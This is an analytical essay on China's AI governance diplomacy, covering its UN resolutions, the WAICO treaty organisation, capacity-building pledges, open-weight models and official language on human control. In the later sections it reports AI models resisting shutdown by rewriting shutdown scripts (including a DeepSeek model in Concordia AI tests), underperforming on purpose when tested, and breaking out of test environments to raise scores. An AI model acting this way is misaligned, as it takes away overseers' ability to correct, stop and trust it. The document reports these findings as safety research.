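# China's official plan for governing AI through the United Nations and capacity sharing

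## China's proposals since 2023 and the role they give the United Nations

China proposes that all states govern artificial intelligence (AI) together, through the United Nations and as formal equals. It wants the countries that lead in AI to help poorer ones build and use the technology, and it opposes the export controls and exclusive alliances that keep advanced chips and know-how from other countries.

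Multilateralism means that formally equal states decide jointly, rather than one power, a small club, or bodies that include companies and civil society. Capacity building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. Here it refers to helping the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, among which China counts itself. Most of these countries have little part in the AI industry today. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the first report of a UN scientific panel.

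President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first general statement of principles on AI governance, at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. Within days, China's Mission to the UN sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building. On 26 July 2025, China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai gathering where it announces much of its international AI policy. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on the same day, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation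 Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

### The principles of 2023

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short text of eleven recommendations. Near the top, it calls on anyone supplying AI products to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". That wording covers foreign meddling in an election, but it would also cover a foreign chatbot whose answers a one-party state regards as subversive.

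China holds that every state should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size, strength or political system. It therefore opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text doesn't name a country, but most diplomats probably understood it to mean the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

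On safety, China recommends testing and assessing AI systems according to risk, with different rules for different levels and kinds of system. It also says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and keep them under human control. The proposals do not define the risk levels or specify who would do the testing.

In its final recommendation, China calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice and supports discussions within the UN on "an international institution to govern AI". Nobody has yet described what powers that institution would have. China also wants decisions by consensus and a "gradual approach", which would let any reluctant state, including China, slow progress.

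### The thirteen points of 2025

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) is longer and more practical. Most of its thirteen points begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage". The plan is not a treaty and has no deadlines, no budget and no way to check compliance, so none of its points is binding.

Six of the points are about spreading AI and building the infrastructure it needs. China asks states to speed up adoption, set up joint research platforms and remove barriers to technology. It wants AI used in manufacturing, health care, education and farming. It also asks states to build clean power, networks and data centres, agree on a common standard for computing power, and help the Global South gain access. It proposes joint standards for energy and water use to limit the environmental impact. It calls on governments to lead by using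 reliable AI in public services and regularly assessing its safety.

Under two further points, on openness and data, states should support open-source communities that cross borders, share technical documentation, and explore a global mechanism for sharing data. But the open flow of technology covers only "non-sensitive" resources, and the free flow of data must also be "lawful" and "orderly", so a government could keep its controls on either and still claim to follow the plan.

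China looks to existing organisations for technical standards, namely the International Telecommunication Union, which is a UN agency, and ISO and the IEC, which write industrial standards. It wants industry to help them move faster. China has invested heavily in standards work in recent years, with mixed results, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

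The plan's tenth point covers safety. Under it, states should assess risks promptly, sort systems into tiers, build a testing regime, and share information about threats and emergency responses. They should also spend more on research that makes AI easier to interpret, and explore ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. The aim is a "widely recognized safety governance framework", but the plan contains no capability threshold at which a developer would have to stop or submit to inspection.

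The last three points cover the UN and capacity building. China asks states to treat the UN as "the main channel" and to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted there in 2024. It also asks them to support a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly had not yet set up. Leading AI countries should offer joint laboratories, training and datasets, and arrange to recognise one another's safety assessments. Under the heading of "multi-stakeholder" governance, China encourages companies and think tanks to exchange experience and cooperate on ethics and safety, but it does not propose that they share in decisions between states.

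### What Xi kept and what he changed

Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and set out China's position in four "observations". In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked states to promote innovation through openness and open source; keep AI secure, controllable and under human control; protect the diversity of civilisations; and improve global governance together, with more help for the Global South.

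Most of this repeats what China said in 2023. The earlier complaint about barriers returned as opposition to "overstretching the national security concept", alongside a short reference to preventing loss of control. China had recommended a gradual approach in 2023, but Xi now wanted a consensus-based framework "at an early date". Culture, previously limited to scattered phrases about respecting differences, became one of the four headings.

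The largest change is that Xi did not renew China's support for talks on a UN institution to govern AI, though he asked states to recognise "the important role of the United Nations". The new institution he presented was WAICO, which its members founded by a separate agreement and based in Shanghai. China does not appear to have dropped the UN, however. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the conference's closing text, assigns the UN a "central role". Two weeks after the speech, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to consult other countries through the UN on the future of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). The closing text also adds passages on advanced AI that are more specific than anything in the 2025 plan. It says that leading companies should give their models guardrails and deploy them safely, and that AI agents, systems that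 act on a user's behalf, should have defined limits and leave a record of what they do.

### The route through the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, which dealt with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in general and had China among its 123 co-sponsors. China led the second, in July, with American support and more than 140 sponsors. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, and neither is binding, as the Associated Press reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (ABC News).

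In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution sponsored by China, the UN General Assembly resolved to narrow the AI divide between and within countries. It encouraged richer members to offer training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which means that the owner of a technology has to consent. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Fu immediately used that phrase to criticize a planned American rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips, telling reporters that the rule would not foster such an environment. The Assembly backed a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, which is much less than a mandate to govern AI and narrower than the role Chinese speeches tend to give it.

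China next gathered supporters through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal circle of interested states that it chairs with Zambia. The group first met on 3 December 2024, five months after the General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution, according to the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026), by Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, must therefore have the order wrong when it credits the group with tabling that resolution. More than 80 other countries sent representatives to the first meeting, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Their attendance shows interest in the subject but is not a count of China's allies.

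The Global Digital Compact committed states to a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue, an idea that came from a UN advisory body rather than from China. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, which the UN General Assembly settled in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report reviewing existing research and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

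So far, the process is limited to producing evidence and discussion. The closest step to a negotiation will be in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas". The results of these consultations will feed into a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel reported that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of control lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies,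 saying that doing so would politicise the evidence.

The six months of consultation before the meeting brought in over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. People and organisations chose whether to write, so the submissions can't be read as an opinion poll, and a government that puts capacity building first may still care about safety. But the governments' ranking matches China's. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the Chinese representative urged it to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

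### One state, one vote

Every member of the General Assembly has one vote, including the United States, which could outvote all other countries combined if votes were allocated by computing power. China, by contrast, often acts there alongside the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that has long pressed for capacity building and fair inclusion in AI governance.

China is also outside the G7 and the OECD, where wealthy democracies drew up their own AI principles. At the Security Council in September 2025, its representatives warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS believes China also wants to dilute American influence through rules that need international consensus, and to gain standing as Washington withdraws. Working through the UN carries little risk for China, because General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations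 and China has a veto in the Security Council, which can bind states.

Critics object that such a system favours governments over the people and companies they govern. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and that its diplomacy at the UN lends legitimacy to this approach while its exports spread the technology. A Chinese language model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever it is deployed. Groups with quite different interests share the complaint. The CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked to take part in the Dialogue "on equal footing with governments". In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups asked states to ensure that everyone affected can participate meaningfully and to include human rights in capacity building.

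Supporters reply that most countries have no seat in any other forum. Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, added that small states often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. Guterres also argued that power is passing from states to a handful of companies and individuals. If he is right, a forum that strengthens governments would correct an imbalance.

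This answer works better for countries than for the people in them. Giving a seat to a government that censors its critics does nothing for those critics, and the split in the Geneva submissions suggests that governments do not simply pass on what others want. The UN bodies partly address this problem by letting companies and civil society groups speak in the Dialogue, but the consultations on priorities in 2027 will be between governments. Developing countries also do not vote as China's followers. Basu finds that they use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider vision, and that many also see value in human rights safeguards.

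### American opposition and the call for a framework

The United States supported both resolutions of 2024 and let the panel and the Dialogue pass by consensus in August 2025. But a month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI similar to one it had supported the year before. The other votes against it came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

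On 12 February 2026 the American delegation forced a recorded vote on appointing the members of the scientific panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and cited sovereignty, the principle on which China bases its case for the UN. The European Union and several American allies welcomed the panel for its scientific independence, so the 117 votes do not measure support for China's programme.

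The US government fears that international bodies will burden American companies and give China influence over the rules, a concern that also appears in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). In Geneva the following month, a White House adviser spoke for the United States, mainly about adoption and growth.

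Guterres has since asked for more than the UN bodies can now deliver. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that could not otherwise take part. The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to hold governments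 to the one-year timetable.

In the same debate, Fu Cong again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and warned against technological barriers and "bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The article reports no Chinese commitment to independent oversight of advanced models, and neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan contains one.

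## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the help offered to developing countries

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation. Its task is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

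Any state may join WAICO. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. These details come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. SESEC mentions no observer status for companies or civil society groups, which fits China's preference for decisions between governments.

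WAICO has three priorities. The first is building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is connecting countries that want AI applications with suppliers. Many of the suppliers will probably be Chinese, since China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, far more than any other member. The third is supporting the UN. None of the three involves inspecting or licensing advanced models.

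The Foreign Ministry's summary omits how the Council votes and who pays for the organisation, both of which will affect how much control China has. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, votes depend largely on how much capital each member subscribes, and China's share of about 26% is enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. If each WAICO member has one vote, the smaller members could outvote China. But if China pays for most of the Secretariat, it will have a large say in staffing and programmes under any voting rule.

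The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (*Decision on Ratifying the Agreement*, 2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify it and would press ahead with bringing the organisation into operation (Cao and Sun, 2026, reporting for the state news agency Xinhua). WAICO was therefore still in preparation almost four months after the ceremony. A treaty of this kind normally takes effect only once a set number of states have ratified it.

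Economic Daily's *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, presents China's quick ratification as proof of its sincerity. Because China proposed the organisation and hosts it, this ratification is weak evidence of how committed the other members are. Their own ratifications and contributions will be better evidence.

### Who has joined and who has not

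Eight more countries signed within about two weeks of the ceremony. Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven the next day, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. The table follows SESEC in counting Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
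|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
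| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, though Guo did not name the newest. The first 37 do not include the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom or any member of the European Union. Several developing countries with large populations or ambitious AI plans are also missing, among them Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. So is India, although the other four original BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) all signed on the first day.

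A Chinese research body cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and people. The population share looks high, since the members have about 40% of the world's people by ordinary population figures. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

WAICO also has only about a quarter as many members as China's 2024 UN resolution had sponsoring countries (more than 140). Sponsoring a resolution requires almost nothing of a government, whereas joining WAICO means ratifying a treaty and possibly paying dues or annoying the United States. Some governments may be waiting to see what the organisation does.

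The members do not form a political bloc. Russia, Belarus and Iran are under Western sanctions, which give them a reason to want another source of technology. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked group that SESEC regards as WAICO's counterpart. India is also a member of that group.

### Whether WAICO supports the UN

Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was China's answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO promises to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

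These promises do not give the UN authority over WAICO. A formal agreement ties the International Telecommunication Union to the UN as a specialised agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency is separate but reports to the General Assembly every year. WAICO could accept a similar arrangement once it is running, and its choice would be a fair test of the claim that it supports the UN.

The World AI Cooperation Organization would be most likely to help through training. The UN has far less money for AI than developing countries need, so courses paid for by China or other members would add to the training already available, and few governments would object to them.

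China's 2025 plan left technical standards to existing international bodies. However, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong, lists harmonising standards and making systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. WAICO will strengthen the existing bodies if it helps its members adopt their standards, but it will weaken them if it writes its own standards and members use those when they buy equipment.

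WAICO could also become a place where members agree on a common position before UN debates. Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI. That ambition is in tension with China's description of the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

### Training, centres and weather warnings

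China's help to developing countries began before WAICO and does not depend on it. In September 2024, Wang presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the UN. In it, China offered to cooperate on digital infrastructure, industrial uses of AI, training and data, and promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The first AI capacity-building workshop opened in Shanghai that month.

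Xi made larger pledges in July 2026. China is to provide 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and supply a weather-warning system called MAZU to 30 countries.

The training works out at 1,000 places a year. Shared equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight places a year, or 38 over the whole period. If only WAICO's members received them, each country apart from China would get about 27 a year. The scale of the training also depends heavily on the length of the courses. A thousand master's degrees would be a serious programme, but a thousand places on two-week courses would add up to about 40 person-years of study annually for the entire developing world.

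These numbers are tiny for training engineers, since a single large university can teach more people, but they are large enough to matter for training officials. A small country might have only a handful of civil servants who work on AI, and 38 trained people could staff its regulator. The places will therefore do more to help governments buy and regulate AI than to help them build it. They may also shape how those officials think about regulation, because China will choose most of the teachers.

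MAZU is probably the most practical of the pledges. The China Meteorological Administration launched it in 2025 to warn of hazards such as storms and floods. Weather forecasting suits countries with few chips because, although training a modern AI weather model takes a large cluster, a trained one can produce a global forecast on a single processor within minutes. A weather service can also easily check the results by comparing its warnings with the storms that came. A country still needs local observations and a way to send warnings to people's phones, or at least to a village loudspeaker.

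The regional centres are harder to judge, because a "cooperation centre" can be anything from a laboratory to an office that holds an annual conference. In the same month the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, issued an action plan for AI cooperation. The commission oversees large investment projects and helps run the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. Its involvement suggests that the government has construction and industry in mind as well as training.

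Most of the evidence that the promised help has been delivered concerns meetings. Institutions from a Global AI Capacity Development Network took part in a round table at the Shanghai conference, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). This shows that the network exists and its members talk to each other. Better evidence would be the number of people who finished a course and still work on AI in their home country a year later, or the number of systems that a country keeps running after the Chinese engineers leave.

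### Open models in countries without chips

None of Xi's three pledges commits China to providing a specific amount of computing power, which most developing countries lack. Only 10% of supercomputer capacity lies outside the United States and China. Divided equally, that would give each of the other 191 UN members about 0.05%, but rich countries hold most of it, so most members have much less. If China lent a tenth of its 15% share, the capacity available to these 191 countries would rise by 15%. But American controls have left China short of advanced chips, and lending that much would worsen the shortage.

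China shares open-weight models more freely. These are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish them, often under licences that allow commercial use. A country that downloads one does not have to pay for training, the most expensive stage.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how much that saves. The company reported that training took about 2.8 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips. A country with a single server of eight such chips would have needed about 40 years to train it. Running the finished model takes far less computing, but it still needs a lot of memory. At one byte for each of V3's 671 billion parameters, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes available on a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. A model with 8 billion parameters,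 compressed to half a byte each, needs only 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, but it is much less capable.

Open weights help a country with few chips use AI on a small scale. A ministry or university can run a good model on one or two servers, keep its data at home and adapt the model to a local language. In 2025, for example, AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. But serving millions of people every day takes many servers and a reliable electricity supply, or a contract with a foreign cloud company. Such a contract restores much of the dependence that the open model had removed.

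Developers who release a model's weights seldom publish all its training data, and without that data and a large computing cluster, nobody can produce the next version. A country that uses Chinese open models therefore depends on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

China's AI export controls of October 2026 make that harder to count on. Beijing had already added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses to its list of export-controlled technologies in 2020, but the new controls came three months after Xi called for openness and open source in Shanghai. An export control cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but depending on how officials apply it, it can affect whether companies publish their next models and what engineers may teach or install abroad.

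The 2025 plan's exception for sensitive technology leaves room for such controls. But the controls weaken China's complaint about American restrictions, because both governments now claim the right to decide which AI is too sensitive to export. Since Beijing can change its policy of openness, developing countries have reason to keep their own copies of the Chinese models they depend on.

### The dependence argument

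Critics fear that Chinese help will tie poor countries to Chinese technology, standards and censorship. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

A country could become dependent on a Chinese supplier without being forced to. Its government might accept a Chinese data centre on easy terms. Its engineers would then learn the software that runs on the data centre's chips, its ministries would build services on top, and officials who trained in China would write purchasing rules around the standards they know. After five years, switching to another supplier would mean rewriting the software and retraining the staff.

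Chinese AI models can bring censorship to the countries that adopt them. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models accordingly. Some of these models avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square even when they run on a server in another country. A school system that builds a history tutor on such a model may not notice the gaps and distortions for some time.

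Defenders reply that users can change an open model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the original avoided, and published the result. This shows that such censorship is not permanent. But Perplexity had skilled staff and plenty of chips, and a government would first have to notice the censorship. Some governments will not want to remove it, since a model that avoids political subjects may suit them.

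The stronger reply is that poor countries usually have to choose between several kinds of dependence, and a free model is often the cheapest. Most leading American models are closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet. The company can raise the price or withdraw the service, and the US government can order it to stop. A Chinese open model on a local server is less exposed to foreign decisions, and a country can run open models from American and European companies alongside it.

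The dependence argument is therefore much more convincing for chips, cloud services and standards than for models. A government can replace a downloaded model in weeks if it has kept its data and software separate, but a data centre may last a decade. The risk of dependence will be affected a good deal by whether WAICO's matching service lets members compare offers from several countries or mainly introduces them to Chinese suppliers.

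## Human control of AI in official policy and in the statements Chinese scientists have signed

Since 2023, China has asked other states to keep AI under human control. Some of its best-known computer scientists ask for much more, including red lines that no system may cross and proof of safety before release. They make these requests through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements on extreme risks. Two of the founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They do not speak for the government, and their signatures do not commit China to anything.

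### The meanings of "controllable"

The word 可控 (kekong), "controllable", appears throughout Chinese AI policy. It can mean that people are able to correct or stop a system. Officials also use it for political control over a model's public output, protection against hackers, and independence from foreign technology. It is usually paired with 安全 (anquan), which means both "safety" and "security". A promise of "safe and controllable" AI may therefore mean preventing chatbots from criticising the Communist Party, avoiding foreign chips with back doors, or preventing models from resisting shutdown.

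Xi was more specific in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for better measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控), which is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, believes this was Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically about AI.

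Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of safety researchers abroad. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal ran an essay in which human control also includes preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech, but Xi gave a prominent place to risks inside the models and to an early warning system. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models have nearly caught up, so dangers that once looked distant and foreign now look like China's own. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, accepts that "control" means more to Xi than stopping a rogue AI, but adds that Xi would certainly want to avoid the disasters safety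 researchers fear.

Webster's reading is the most plausible, and a document that Chinese regulators oversaw two months later supports it.

### What the rules ask of developers

In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version of its guidance on AI risks. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and asks whether the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. The committee also describes behaviours that safety researchers in the West study: some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task, while others performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores.

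In the same chapter, TC260 covers invented answers and biased data, and repeats China's 2023 complaint about disrupted supply chains. It classifies both models that deceive their testers and American export controls as inherent safety risks of AI.

The committee advises regulators to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it. It wants separate duties for developers, service providers and users, and favours "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision. It also calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks, but describes innovation as the "first priority".

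The framework is not compulsory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the news programme *News 1+1* that it is guidance, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

The binding rules are narrower. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and file their algorithms with the regulator. These rules do not cover models that are still in training or used only in-house. The legislature later added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, but according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the clause created no new obligations for developers. *AI Safety in China #21* reported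 that China's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms, not the dangers of the most advanced models. Chinese developers therefore have firm legal duties about what their chatbots tell the public, but the guidance on ensuring that people can switch a model off is mostly advisory.

### The risks of open weights

Releasing a model's weights makes control harder, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair or recall the copies. TC260 lists both problems. It also criticises closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can't easily inspect.

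According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found in November 2026 tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for an open release, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

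Beijing could stop developers from releasing open-weight models but has not. Webster infers that officials did not consider the leading Chinese models an unacceptable risk when developers released them. Open weights have brought China users, goodwill and a cheaper alternative to American models. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since the state already monitors the platforms on which people would have to organise. He thinks officials would be more likely to change policy after cyberattacks on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen. Even then, they might require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data instead of banning release.

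Officials may also be counting on Chinese developers trailing American companies. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the American companies, then roughly six months ahead, would probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. This safeguard is weak because it works only if the American company notices the danger and discloses it, and the warning time shrinks as Chinese developers catch up.

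The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would give the state a checkpoint. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies and apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it over the internet. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The stated concerns are national security and competition with Washington. The state could also run safety tests at this checkpoint, but so far its main purpose seems to be keeping know-how in China.

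In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that compares each new model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company may release the weights of a model that falls below the best existing open model. Releasing a model that matches or exceeds it requires more analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of the areas, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that the model stays below its red lines by a safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Testers must also examine the model without the safeguards of the online service.

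Judging new models against existing open ones could let the whole field gradually become more dangerous, because each release by any company raises the threshold below which the next one counts as safe to publish. DeepSeek also wrote the policy itself, so it can change it.

### Yao and Zhang

Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. He is the only Chinese scientist to have received it. In 2004 he left Princeton for Tsinghua, where he built up the university's best-known programme for young computer scientists. In the 1980s he showed how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. The branch of cryptography that grew out of this work might one day help a country check a rival's claims about an AI system without seeing its secrets.

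Zhang ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and was president of the search company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

Both men co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that people could "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". At WAIC that year, Yao spoke of AI as a possible threat to human survival, and also of more familiar dangers such as data theft and mass unemployment.

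Zhang shares the concern but calls himself an optimist, and he often argues that people have the wisdom to steer technologies as well as invent them. He has predicted that AI will match people at handling information within a few years but will need much longer in the physical world and in biology, which would leave more time to prepare. His proposals also reflect his industry background. He wants labels on AI-generated content, a registered owner for every robot and agent, and a fixed share of AI spending for safety.

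### The five statements

Yao and Zhang launched the dialogues with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, the month in which Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The signatories asked states to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Under their proposal, a developer would have to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. This is difficult to reconcile with open weights, since the developer does not know where all the copies are. The signatories also asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside safety research in the same proportion.

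In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists spelled out the red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
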